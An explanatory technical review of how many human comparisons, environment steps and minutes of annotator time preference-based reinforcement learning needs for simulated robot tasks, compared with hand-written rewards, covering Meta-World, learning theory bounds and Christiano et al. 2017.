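# Data efficiency of human comparisons and environment rewards in robot control

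## Rewards, comparisons and what each costs

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A real or simulated robot attempts a task, a number called the reward measures how well the attempt is going, and an algorithm adjusts the controller to make high rewards more frequent. Usually an engineer writes a formula for the reward, and a simulator or a set of sensors evaluates it. The alternative, which took its modern form around 2011, is to ask people. A person picks the better of two short clips of the robot, and a neural network learns a reward from many such picks. This is called preference-based reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats the first as a special case of the second, though many writers use the terms interchangeably.

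If a robot learns from human comparisons, an engineer does not have to write a reward function. The robot still has to practice, however, and people have to spend time making the comparisons. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how hard the reward function would be to write.

### Two rewards for opening a drawer

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) describes 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm, such as opening a drawer. At every time step the controller receives 39 numbers: the position of the gripper, how far open it is, the positions and orientations of the objects, the same readings from the previous step, and the position of the goal. It outputs four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to control the fingers. The policy is the function that maps the 39 numbers to the four, and in practice it is a neural network. In the paper's experiments, an attempt lasts up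 to 500 steps. A trajectory is the record of what the robot observed and did during an attempt, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, often a second or two. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards discounted a little. The policy is trained to make the return as large as possible.

A dense reward scores every step. For the drawer, Yu and colleagues use

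$$R = 5\,\big[\,L(\text{handle to target}) + L(\text{gripper to handle})\,\big]$$

where each *L* turns a distance into a score. It equals 1 when the distance is within a tolerance (2 cm for the handle, 1 cm for the gripper) and falls off smoothly beyond that. The gripper's distance counts horizontal error three times as heavily as vertical error. A perfect step earns 10, and an arm that has only moved nearer the handle already earns more than one that has not.

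A sparse reward for the same task is much shorter: 1 if the handle is within 3 cm of its target, 0 otherwise.

The history of the Meta-World benchmark suggests that a dense reward formula takes more work to write than it appears to. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) recount in *Meta-World+* that the first release had one primary reward, written for lifting an object over a wall and setting it down, and that the designers made the other tasks' rewards by deleting steps from it. On some tasks, policies trained on these rewards never succeeded often, however long the training. For the second release, the designers wrote 50 mostly separate functions. They wanted PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to solve each task within 20 million time steps, and where it fell short they could add terms to the formula until it did. They ended with a success rate of roughly 90% on at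 least 45 of the 50 tasks. Checking a formula this way takes a training run, so these rewards took a good deal of simulation and engineering time before anyone else could use them ready-made.

The drawer formula also needs the positions of the handle and gripper to about a centimetre. A simulator already has these in memory, but a robot in a real kitchen has to measure them. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the usual remedies: a vision system that locates the objects, rules of thumb computed from pixels, or extra sensors in the environment. In *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016), a door-opening robot's baseline reward came from a motion sensor in the door handle. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes a walking robot whose speed was measured by a motion-capture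 system. These methods work, but they tie the reward to one door or one laboratory. For this reason, *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) uses only Meta-World's success test in its experiments, not its dense rewards.

Training can also exploit errors in a dense reward. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that shaping a reward to make it easier to learn from tends to reward behaviour that merely accompanies success. In the drawer task, a policy that rests the gripper on the handle and never pulls collects about half the maximum reward at every step. The newest substitutes, vision-language models that estimate progress from camera images, have a similar weakness. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* that inaccurate estimates can lead a policy into states that look right but are not successes. Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026),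 who train such a model in *DenseReward*, still call the design of dense rewards "an open and largely unsolved problem".

The sparse reward avoids most of this, but it gives an untrained policy little to learn from. Such a policy moves the arm mostly at random and rarely opens a drawer, so nearly every attempt earns zero and the algorithm has no basis for favouring one action over another. In the experiments in *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021), training worked on the sparse reward alone when random movement could reach the goal, but more distant goals required a dense reward or a technique for reinterpreting failed attempts. Even after the first successes, a single number at the end of several hundred actions does not show which of them mattered.

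How much a policy needs a dense reward depends on what it has already learned. Liu and colleagues report that a policy trained from scratch on success alone may never converge. The dense reward made a much smaller difference when Fang and colleagues fine-tuned a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. Results with their dense reward added to the success signal were equal to or better than those with the success signal alone.

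### From comparisons to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that most later work follows. A person sees two segments of one to two seconds each and says which is better or that they are equally good. The person can also say that the two can't be compared, and the system then drops the pair. Each answered comparison is one label. The reward model is a neural network that takes an observation and an action and outputs a number. Training adjusts the network so that its numbers fit the labels.

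The link between numbers and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for deriving scores from pairwise contests and a relative of the Elo ratings in chess. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the predicted rewards summed over each segment. The predicted probability that a person prefers segment 1 is

$$P = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}}$$

and the cross-entropy loss for one label is

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\,\mu_1 \ln P + \mu_2 \ln(1-P)\,\big]$$

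with $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the person chose segment 1, the reverse if the person chose segment 2, and one half each for a tie. Fitting the reward model means making the total of these losses small.

Suppose the reward model gives segment 1 a sum of 3 and segment 2 a sum of 2. Then *P* is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. The loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ if the person preferred segment 1 and $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$ if they preferred segment 2. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the difference between the two sums equals the gap between prediction and label, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The less expected label therefore produces a gradient nearly three times as large.

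The formula uses only the difference between the sums. Sums of 103 and 102 would give the same 0.73, so labels never fix the zero of the reward scale. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before the policy trains on them. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe a more practical drawback of relying on differences: a person who finds one clip better than another cannot add that both are bad.

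People also make mistakes, even on obvious pairs. The formula alone gives such a mistake a probability near zero, so the loss on it can grow without limit. Christiano and colleagues instead assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability of either answer from falling below 0.05, which limits the loss on a single label to about 3.

A label covers a whole clip and doesn't identify the moment that made it better. The reward model can learn which moments matter only from many labels, as similar moments appear in clips that people prefer and in clips that they don't.

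### The training loop

For the drawer, the current policy first moves the arm for some thousands of steps, and the computer stores the trajectories. It then cuts out pairs of segments and shows them to a person, who early on may be choosing between a gripper that drifts towards the drawer and one that moves towards the ceiling. The reward model trains on all the labels so far. A reinforcement learning algorithm then improves the policy, using the reward model's output in place of the environment reward, and the improved policy produces new behaviour for the person to compare. The comparisons have to continue as the behaviour changes, because a reward model trained only on early, aimless movements has no basis for scoring a gripper that is holding the handle.

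Any reinforcement learning algorithm can do the last step, but two recur throughout this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gathers a batch of experience with the current policy and makes the actions that did better than expected more likely, while limiting how far one update can shift the policy. It then discards the batch and gathers another. Soft actor-critic (SAC) keeps its experience in a buffer. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that follows from taking an action in a given situation, with a bonus for keeping actions varied. The critic can learn from old experience, so SAC can generally use less new experience than PPO.

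With a learned reward the buffer causes a difficulty, because the rewards in it come from earlier versions of the reward model. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, describe the cure, which is to recompute every stored reward each time the reward model changes. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by choosing algorithms of PPO's kind. (Another family of methods, direct preference optimisation or DPO, has no separate reward model and trains the policy on the labelled pairs themselves.)

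### Labels, minutes and steps

A paper that calls its method efficient can mean any of three things. Feedback efficiency is how few labels (answered comparisons) the method needs, and sample efficiency is how few environment steps the robot or simulator has to run. The third is how little human time the method takes, which neither of the other two determines.

The time people take to label comparisons varies. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds on an average query, so 700 labels would take 35 minutes to an hour. Participants in White and colleagues' study made about 8.7 comparisons a minute, so 700 would take them about 80 minutes. White and colleagues also note that similar clips take longer to judge and produce less reliable answers. This is a problem because a policy that has nearly converged generates mostly similar clips.

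People who compare clips spend only part of a session answering. In the human experiment of *RIME* (2024), a study of training with unreliable labels, each person spent about 5 minutes labelling a simulated hopping robot and about 15 more waiting for the policy to train and the next clips to appear. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), sessions ran from 22 minutes to an hour depending on the task, and the experimenters could not fully separate answering from waiting. A label count would leave out this waiting, which made the total time about four times the labelling time in the first study and lengthened it by an unknown factor in the second.

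Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Very short clips used human time inefficiently because people needed a moment to understand any scene, so the team chose the shortest length at which viewing time began to grow in proportion to clip length. Compared with earlier experiments that asked people about whole trajectories, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the time, so each comparison took less than about a tenth as much human time.

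Researchers can also change the question they ask annotators. White and colleagues had people rate single clips on a scale, which they did at about 14 ratings a minute. *Beyond Labels* (2026), which concerns judgements of images rather than robots, picks each question by the information it should yield per second of the annotator's time. Researchers could do the same calculation in robot studies if they timed their annotators.

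Environment steps are the easiest requirement to overlook because they take little time or effort in simulation. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers supplied 400 labels for a window-opening task, 20 after every 10,000 steps over the first 200,000, or one label per 500 steps. The Meta-World designers' PPO runs used no labels and up to 20 million steps. On a physical arm that takes ten steps a second, 200,000 steps last five and a half hours and 20 million last 23 days. Robot time often requires human time too, because somebody must put the objects back between attempts. Yu and colleagues single out this effort as an obstacle to learning outside simulation.

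A method can therefore use little of one resource and a lot of another. Preference learning on top of PPO may need only a few hundred labels and still run the simulator for millions of steps. Which saving matters more depends on prices. For their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that a training run cost about $25 in computing and that its roughly 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings in labels were already bringing diminishing returns. The costs would compare differently for a real robot.

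### One bit against a number at every step

A choice between two clips gives "at most one bit of information", according to *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, so 700 two-way labels give at most 700 bits, or less than 90 bytes. An "equally good" option raises the maximum slightly. A two-way answer gives a full bit only when both choices are equally likely. If the reward model already predicts the answer with probability 0.73, as in the example above, the answer gives 0.84 bits on average, and if the model is nearly certain, it gives almost none. For this reason, work such as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) focuses on choosing which pairs to ask about.

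A dense reward supplies 500 numbers in a single drawer attempt. Neighbouring steps have almost the same reward, so the raw count exaggerates the advantage over a comparison, but the advantage is still large. A sparse reward records only success or failure, so each attempt yields at most one bit, the same limit as a comparison. For a policy that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average is 0.08 bits. A person can often still rank two failures, for example because one gripper got closer to the handle. Early in training, one comparison may therefore provide more information than several whole attempts scored only on success.

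A few hundred bits of human feedback can be enough because the reward model generalises. Once it has learned from the labels, it scores every step the robot takes, including the great majority that no person saw, so the policy trains on a dense signal. Statistical theory can bound the number of labels needed, but in practice researchers find it by experiment.

### What counts as matching the environment reward

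Researchers seldom count comparisons made by people. They usually use a scripted teacher, a program that adds up the hidden environment reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the larger sum. Lee and colleagues also built versions that make mistakes or skip questions. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most research on human preferences in robotics still relies on such a stand-in because collecting real answers costs too much. Label counts from these experiments measure feedback efficiency, but not how much time people would spend answering.

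Researchers also use the hidden environment reward to measure label efficiency. They train one policy on that reward and another, with the same algorithm, on a reward model, then count how many labels the second needs to match the first. Lee and colleagues report a normalised return, the average return of the preference-trained policy divided by that of the reward-trained one, so 1 means parity. For manipulation tasks such as the drawer, they use the success rate. The comparison is fairest when both policies get the same number of environment steps.

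Policies trained on human preferences can outperform those trained on the hand-written reward, because a learned reward is sometimes easier to learn from. Christiano and colleagues' preference-trained policies did slightly better on a few tasks. The comparison also depends on which version of the hand-written reward is used. McLean and colleagues ran the same algorithms on both releases of the Meta-World rewards, and a multi-task method called PaCo succeeded 26% of the time on a set of ten tasks with the old formulas and 74% with the new ones. A preference-trained policy with a 60% success rate would beat the first baseline and lose to the second, even though it was trained on the same labels.

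## What theory says about learning from comparisons

Comparisons carry less information than rewards, because the rewards of two clips determine which clip is better, but knowing which is better does not give the rewards. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) found in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that learning from comparisons need not be much harder than learning from rewards, as long as people's answers follow from some underlying reward through a known formula.

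### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons of equally long clips cannot reveal the offset of the reward, because answers depend only on the difference between the sums. This is harmless in the drawer task if every attempt lasts 500 steps, because an offset then changes every policy's return equally. The offset matters when the policy affects how long an attempt lasts. For example, if an attempt ends when a walking robot falls, a positive offset favours staying upright and a large negative one favours falling immediately.

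Whether comparisons reveal the scale of rewards depends on how people make mistakes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited comparisons would determine about the reward. Under the logistic (Bradley-Terry) formula, people err more often when two clips are close in reward, so the error rate shows the size of the gap. If they pick the same clip 73% of the time, the gap is 1, and if they pick it 98% of the time, the gap is about 4. People who never erred, or a scripted teacher that always prefers the clip with the larger total reward, would reveal only which clip is better, so in the long run their answers are less informative than noisy ones.

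When actions have predictable results, a ranking of trajectories is enough to choose the best action, because the robot can pick the top-ranked trajectory however large the differences in reward are. A ranking is not enough when results are random, as the following example, adapted from Wang and colleagues, shows. People always prefer a cup on the shelf to a cup on the table, and a cup on the table to a broken cup. The cup starts on the table, and a hasty lift puts it on the shelf half the time and breaks it half the time. Rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 for the three outcomes match these preferences and give the lift an average reward of 0.25, so lifting is better than leaving the cup alone, which earns 0. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 match the preferences equally well, but give the lift an average of −0.25, so leaving the cup alone is better. Even unlimited error-free comparisons between these outcomes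 therefore can't determine whether the robot should lift the cup.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes which policy has the highest return. It does affect SAC, which adds a bonus for varied actions, because doubling the rewards halves the relative weight of that bonus.

Comparisons also don't constrain the reward for events that cannot happen during training. If a simulated gripper never slips, no comparison includes a slip, so the reward model's output for a slip on a real arm is unreliable.

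### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Wang and colleagues put a program, which they call a preference-to-reward interface, between people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm runs as usual, and the interface gives it an approximate reward whenever it needs one.

1. A random policy runs once, and its trajectory becomes a fixed reference. Every reward function in some chosen class starts as a candidate.
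2. For each new trajectory, the interface checks how much better than the reference it is under each candidate. If the candidates agree to within a small tolerance, the interface returns that difference as the reward, and nobody has to answer a question.
3. If the candidates disagree, people compare the trajectory with the reference many times. The interface converts the share of favourable answers into a difference in reward. With the logistic formula, 73 favourable answers out of 100 give a difference of 1.0.
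4. The interface stores the result and discards candidates that fit the collected differences badly.

The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, that the learning algorithm tolerates small errors in the reward, and that the link function is known and its slope stays above some positive number α. The link function turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred.

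The third assumption is hard to drop. The cup example shows what goes wrong if the slope is zero. For an unknown curve, Wang and colleagues construct a case in which people prefer the best of three outcomes to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle to the worst 80%, and the best to the worst 90.3%. Two different curves explain these figures exactly. Now suppose that a gamble gives the best outcome with probability 0.61 and the worst with 0.39. Under the logistic curve it is slightly worse than a sure middle outcome, and under the other curve slightly better. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round, which would make the gamble worse under both.)

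Under these assumptions, the number of environment steps is the same as the algorithm would need with the true reward. The number of labels is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

where *g* is the error in the reward that the algorithm tolerates. The eluder dimension, *d*, is roughly the number of trajectories whose reward the earlier answers fail to pin down. For a reward that is a weighted sum of ten known features, *d* is about ten. The square arises because about *d* trajectories lead to questions, and each needs a number of comparisons proportional to *d*.

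This bound does not include the number of environment steps. If people labelled every trajectory, the number of labels would grow as the robot practised. Learning the whole reward before training the policy would avoid this growth, but Wang and colleagues point out that collecting suitable trajectories is then at least as hard as the original learning problem.

The bound can still be large. For a problem with *N* combinations of state and action and episodes of *H* steps, getting within ε of the best return takes $H^3N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and $H^2N^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 1,000 combinations and 50 steps, that is 20/α² labels per episode. The logistic slope never exceeds 1/4, so α is at most 1/4 and the ratio is at least 320. If the reward depends on only ten known features, about 100 replaces *N*² in the label bound, and the ratio can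 fall to one label per 31 episodes. The number of labels depends mainly on how complicated the reward is, and much less on how difficult the movement is.

The slope is a bigger problem. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the total rewards of two ten-step trajectories can differ by 10. At that difference 1/α is about 22,000, and the bound contains its square. Wang and colleagues conjectured that a local measure of the slope could replace this worst case. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) proves a similar result for one-off choices rather than sequences of movements. The main term of its bound uses the slope at the best option. Near the end of learning, the learner compares options that are almost equally good, and the curve is steep there. The paper concludes that preferences are as statistically efficient as direct rewards,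 although the worst-case slope remains in a lower-order term.

The gap also looks small for offline learning. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the proof for preferences differs from the proof for one numerical score per trajectory only in one term, which measures errors in the learned reward.

### When no reward fits the answers

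People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle, so there is no best policy in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues look instead for a von Neumann winner, a policy that people prefer to any other at least half the time. This policy may have to choose at random. If the cycle is perfectly symmetrical, it picks each of the three options a third of the time.

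One way to find the winner is to let two learners practise in separate copies of the environment. A person compares their results, and the preferred learner receives a reward of 1 and the other 0. If people judge only the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is, existing algorithms that handle changing rewards can train the learners. But every round needs a label, because no reward model replaces human judgments between questions. The number of labels therefore grows with the robot's practice, which the interface avoided.

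Learning from comparisons can also change the goal from maximising average reward to winning most comparisons. A policy that does slightly better than a cautious one 60% of the time and wrecks the robot the other 40% would win most comparisons, but its average reward could be very low. The von Neumann winner is guaranteed to match the reward-maximising policy only if a reward explains the preferences and actions have predictable results. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) demonstrates another drawback in its proof, which constructs a problem where the comparisons that reveal the best option also lead the learner into worse states for the rest of the episode.

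### How much an answer reveals about a gap

A small calculation shows why the slope matters. Suppose people compare the same two clips 100 times, independently, and their answers follow the logistic formula. If *p* is the probability that they prefer the first clip, the standard error of the estimated reward gap is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{100\,p(1-p)}}$$

Alternatively, people could score each clip 100 times, with noise of standard deviation 1 on each score. The standard error of the estimated gap is then $\sqrt{2/100}$, or about 0.14, regardless of the gap's size.

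| True gap | Probability of preferring the first clip | Standard error from 100 comparisons | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 200 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 254 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.31 | 476 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.75 | 2,831 |

At a gap of 4, only about two answers in 100 favor the worse clip. If one does, the estimated gap is 4.6, and if three do, it is 3.5. About one time in six, none do and the estimate is infinite, so even the standard error of 0.75 understates the uncertainty. If people also answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the standard error rises to about 1.6 at a gap of 4, but only to 0.22 at a tie.

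Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, prove a more general version. The error shrinks at the same rate with more comparisons as with more scores, but the guarantee for comparisons weakens as the gaps between items grow. The choice then depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. In seven online experiments with 100 people each, people made fewer mistakes when they compared items than when they scored them. For distances between cities, 17% of direct comparisons were wrong, compared with 46% of those the researchers derived from people's numerical estimates. Participants also finished the comparison version sooner in all seven experiments. This is a reason to prefer comparisons to human scores, but not to a simulator's rewards, which have no such noise.

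The calculation suggests avoiding pairs with an obvious answer. When the gap is 4, a few labels are enough to establish which clip is better, but the size of the gap is hard to measure. If the size of a large gap matters, it helps to compare clips that fall in between. For a gap of 8, 100 direct comparisons give a standard error of about 5.5. Dividing the same 100 comparisons equally among four steps of 2, using three intermediate clips, reduces the standard error to 1.2. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) likewise relates the number of labels needed to the margins between items and how well the compared pairs connect them.

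A predicted tie is more useful to ask about when plausible reward models disagree about which clip is better. If they all rate the two clips as equal, the answer adds little, and people find near-identical clips hard to judge.

### Fewer questions, larger losses

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, build an algorithm on this idea. In each round, the two latest policies each produce a trajectory. The algorithm randomly samples reward models that are plausible given the labels so far, and requests a label only if their average disagreement about the pair exceeds a threshold. Using two different policies avoids the near-identical pairs that a single, nearly settled policy tends to produce.

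Wu and Sun measure losses by regret, the total amount by which the policies' returns fall short of the best policy's over all *T* rounds. Their threshold sets a number β between 0 and 1/2. Regret grows as $T^{1-\beta}$ and the number of labels as $T^{2\beta}$, so halving the regret takes four times as many labels. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, β = 1/2 gives a regret of 100 with a label in every round, while β = 1/4 gives a regret of 1,000 with 100 labels.

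An earlier lower bound, which Wu and Sun cite, shows that no algorithm can improve on this tradeoff between labels and performance as *T* grows. For rewards and dynamics that are linear in *d* known features, the bound on the number of labels contains $d^4$, and Wu and Sun say that such factors may be loose. The result therefore shows how performance improves with more labels, but it can't be used to calculate how many a laboratory should collect.

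### Starting from demonstrations

The losses can be much smaller if the policy stays near a good starting point. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies one-off choices with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Regret, which here includes the penalty, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the learner needs no special exploration. However, the constant multiplying that logarithm grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. The work is aimed at language models.

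For control, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a method they call BRIDGE. It first trains a policy to copy expert demonstrations, which is called behavioural cloning. It then draws a boundary around the cloned policy that should contain the expert's policy, and uses preferences only to choose among policies inside. With *n* demonstrations, the radius of this region shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The regret over *T* rounds of preference learning is at most of the order of

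$$\sqrt{T\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{T}{n}\right)} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma}}$$

where γ is the smallest probability with which the expert visits any state and action that it visits at all. For 1,000 rounds and γ = 0.01, and again without constants, the bound is 168 with 10 demonstrations, 36 with 1,000 and 4 with 100,000. It goes to zero as demonstrations accumulate, but this is partly because the analysis assumes that the expert is optimal. With unlimited demonstrations from an optimal expert, cloning alone would be enough. The bound does not show that preferences can correct a mediocre demonstrator.

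Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE on two tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a random target, BRIDGE received 20 demonstrations of 50 steps each. In Ant, where a four-legged robot walks forwards, it received 30 demonstrations of 100 steps each. A scripted teacher supplied the preferences using the true reward. Over 20 random seeds, BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret on both tasks than cloning alone or preference learning without the boundary. More demonstrations reduced regret further on Reacher. BRIDGE performed like ordinary preference learning when the boundary was too wide, and the boundary excluded the best policies when it was too narrow.

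The quality of demonstrations also mattered. In a small grid world, 1,000 clean demonstrations cut the candidate policies to 8% of the original set, but 95% remained when a random action replaced the expert's 20% of the time.

The MuJoCo version differs considerably from the theory. The program made a pool of candidates by adding small or large amounts of noise to the cloned policy, and used preferences only to select among them. It also measured distance between policies differently and did not learn the dynamics. Each round used ten labels for one pair of policies, so a run of 200 rounds used 2,000 labels. These experiments are evidence that demonstrations narrow the search. However, the demonstrations came from experts that Macuglia and colleagues had trained on the environment reward, and regret measures how far a policy falls short of those experts. The experiments therefore do not show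 how many labels it takes to match such an expert without its demonstrations.

### Deep networks and real people

Most of these bounds depend on the eluder dimension or a similar measure, which is small for weighted sums of known features, but reward models in robotics are usually neural networks. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite one earlier guarantee for networks, but it covers only very wide ones, which train almost like linear models. The interface would also have to check every network that fits the labels, which is impossible in practice. Comparing a handful of separately trained networks is a workable substitute, but the proof does not cover it. The learning algorithm also needs a guarantee, and Wu and Sun note that practical work often leaves open whether PPO explores enough.

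The theory also relies on uncertain models of how people answer. Repeated comparisons help only if the answers are independent, but a person who sees the same pair 100 times will probably repeat the first answer. People may also judge a clip by how far each action falls short of the best one available, rather than by adding up rewards. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), modeling judgments this way has better properties for identifying the reward, but using a reward model that assumes sums would misinterpret the answers.

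Consistent bias does more damage than random error. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) consider *M* labellers who each compare one pair per episode for *K* episodes. Their algorithm has a regret of about $\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$, where ω is the total amount by which a labeller's preference probabilities differ from the ideal ones over all the episodes. With 10,000 episodes and four labellers, the first term is 50. If each labeller's probabilities are always off by five percentage points, ω is 500. Hiring 100 labellers reduces the first term to 10 but leaves ω at 500. An algorithm that pools the labels as if they were unbiased can do far worse, with regret that grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the ω term in general.

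## Christiano et al. 2017: 700 human comparisons for simulated robots

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks to measure how many labels are needed in practice, which can't be determined from the bounds in the previous section. Policies trained with 700 labels per task performed nearly as well as policies trained on the environment reward. Earlier experiments had used systems with four degrees of freedom and rewards based on hand-coded features, whereas these robots had up to dozens of degrees of freedom and the reward model received no such features.

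### The tasks and the people

The tasks came from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test problems, and ran in the MuJoCo simulator. In five of them, a robot has to travel. Hopper has one leg, Walker and Cheetah have two, Ant has four, and Swimmer is a chain of links. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In the two pendulum tasks, a cart balances one or two hinged poles.

For each task, the team trained policies on the environment reward, on 350, 700 and 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, and on 700 labels from people. They scored every policy by the environment reward. The results for the reward and the scripted teacher are averages of five runs, but the team ran each task only once with human labels.

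Contractors who were unfamiliar with the tasks and the algorithm labelled six of the tasks, and one of the researchers labelled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short. The contractors worked from a written guide with a few sentences on each task. For Hopper, the guide told them to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by height. For Reacher, staying at a medium distance from the target throughout a clip counted as better than being near for a while and far for a while. The contractors were therefore applying someone else's rule, so the experiment measures how well people can convey a known goal through comparisons, not how well comparisons capture a person's own taste.

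### How the system used the labels

Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task. The reward model was small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, but it still had more than 4,000 weights to fit to 700 labels and could easily have memorised them. To prevent this, the system set aside about 37% of the labels as a check and adjusted a penalty on large weights until the loss on those labels was 1.1 to 1.5 times the loss on the rest.

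The system trained three such networks, called an ensemble. Each network learned from its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so the three differed most where the labels gave little information. The system put the three outputs on a common scale and averaged them to get the policy's reward. It trained all three networks on the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time.

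The system also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show people. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each network predict which clip a person would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. A pair goes to a person if the three networks give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, but probably not if all three give it 50%.

A quarter of the labels, 175 out of 700, were for comparisons between clips of an untrained policy moving at random. After that, the labelling rate fell to half its initial value after 2 million time steps and a quarter after 6 million. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward early on and kept some labels for behaviour that appeared only later.

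The team trained the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that also limits each update and discards old experience. They kept the usual settings, except that they added a bonus for varied actions when the policy trained on the reward model, because a changing reward requires more exploration.

### What 700 labels achieved

With 700 labels, the policies nearly matched those trained on the environment reward on all eight tasks. Average performance was similar, but training was less stable and the results varied more. With 1,400 scripted labels, the policies did slightly better than the reward-trained ones.

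Human labels were usually a little less effective than scripted ones. On the worst tasks they were half as efficient, so 700 human labels were about as useful as 350 scripted ones. On other tasks the two were equally efficient, and on Ant human labels did significantly better.

### Why labels can beat the reward

It is odd that training on 1,400 labels could work better than training on the reward a program used to generate them. A conference reviewer of Christiano et al. (2017) objected that the labels should do strictly worse because they came from the reward, and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

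The researchers' explanation is reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards that guide a policy towards good behaviour before it earns the main reward. Shaping can backfire. If an engineer gives Ant 10 points whenever it stands up, a policy can collect points by repeatedly falling over and standing up again. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping never changes which policy is best if every state has a value, called a potential, and the extra reward for each move is the change in potential. If standing is worth 10 and lying down 0, standing up earns 10 and falling loses 10, so the cycle gains nothing (ignoring discounting). Without more knowledge of the task, any other kind of extra reward could change which policy is best.

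A reward model may add unintended shaping. According to Christiano and colleagues, it gives positive rewards to all behaviour that is typically followed by high reward. Suppose Ant plants a leg at the start of a clip and surges forward half a second later. The environment reward comes with the surge. The label covers the whole clip, so the reward model may give some of the credit to planting the leg. The policy then receives a reward closer in time to the action that produced the surge.

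This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it on its own. The conference version of the paper adds that the difference may come from the scale of the rewards or from the bonus for varied actions. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a newer method, whose policies, trained on scripted comparisons, matched or exceeded SAC on Walker2d, Hopper, Swimmer and Humanoid. However, the program generated 256 new pairs for every training update, so the result is evidence that comparisons can be a good training signal when they require no human effort, but it provides little evidence about how few are enough.

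The Ant result has a simpler explanation, which is that the human and scripted labels were based on different standards. Both kinds of label went through the same system, so neither the scale of the rewards nor the bonus explains the difference between them. Contractors had instructions to put standing upright first, then the height of the body, and to consider speed only when both robots or neither were upright. The environment reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. Scripted labels based on the total reward might rank an ant sliding forwards on its back above one that has just managed to stand. Contractors would choose the standing ant, which is closer to walking. An engineer could have written the same priorities into a formula, so the advantage on Ant probably came more from the instructions than from human judgement.

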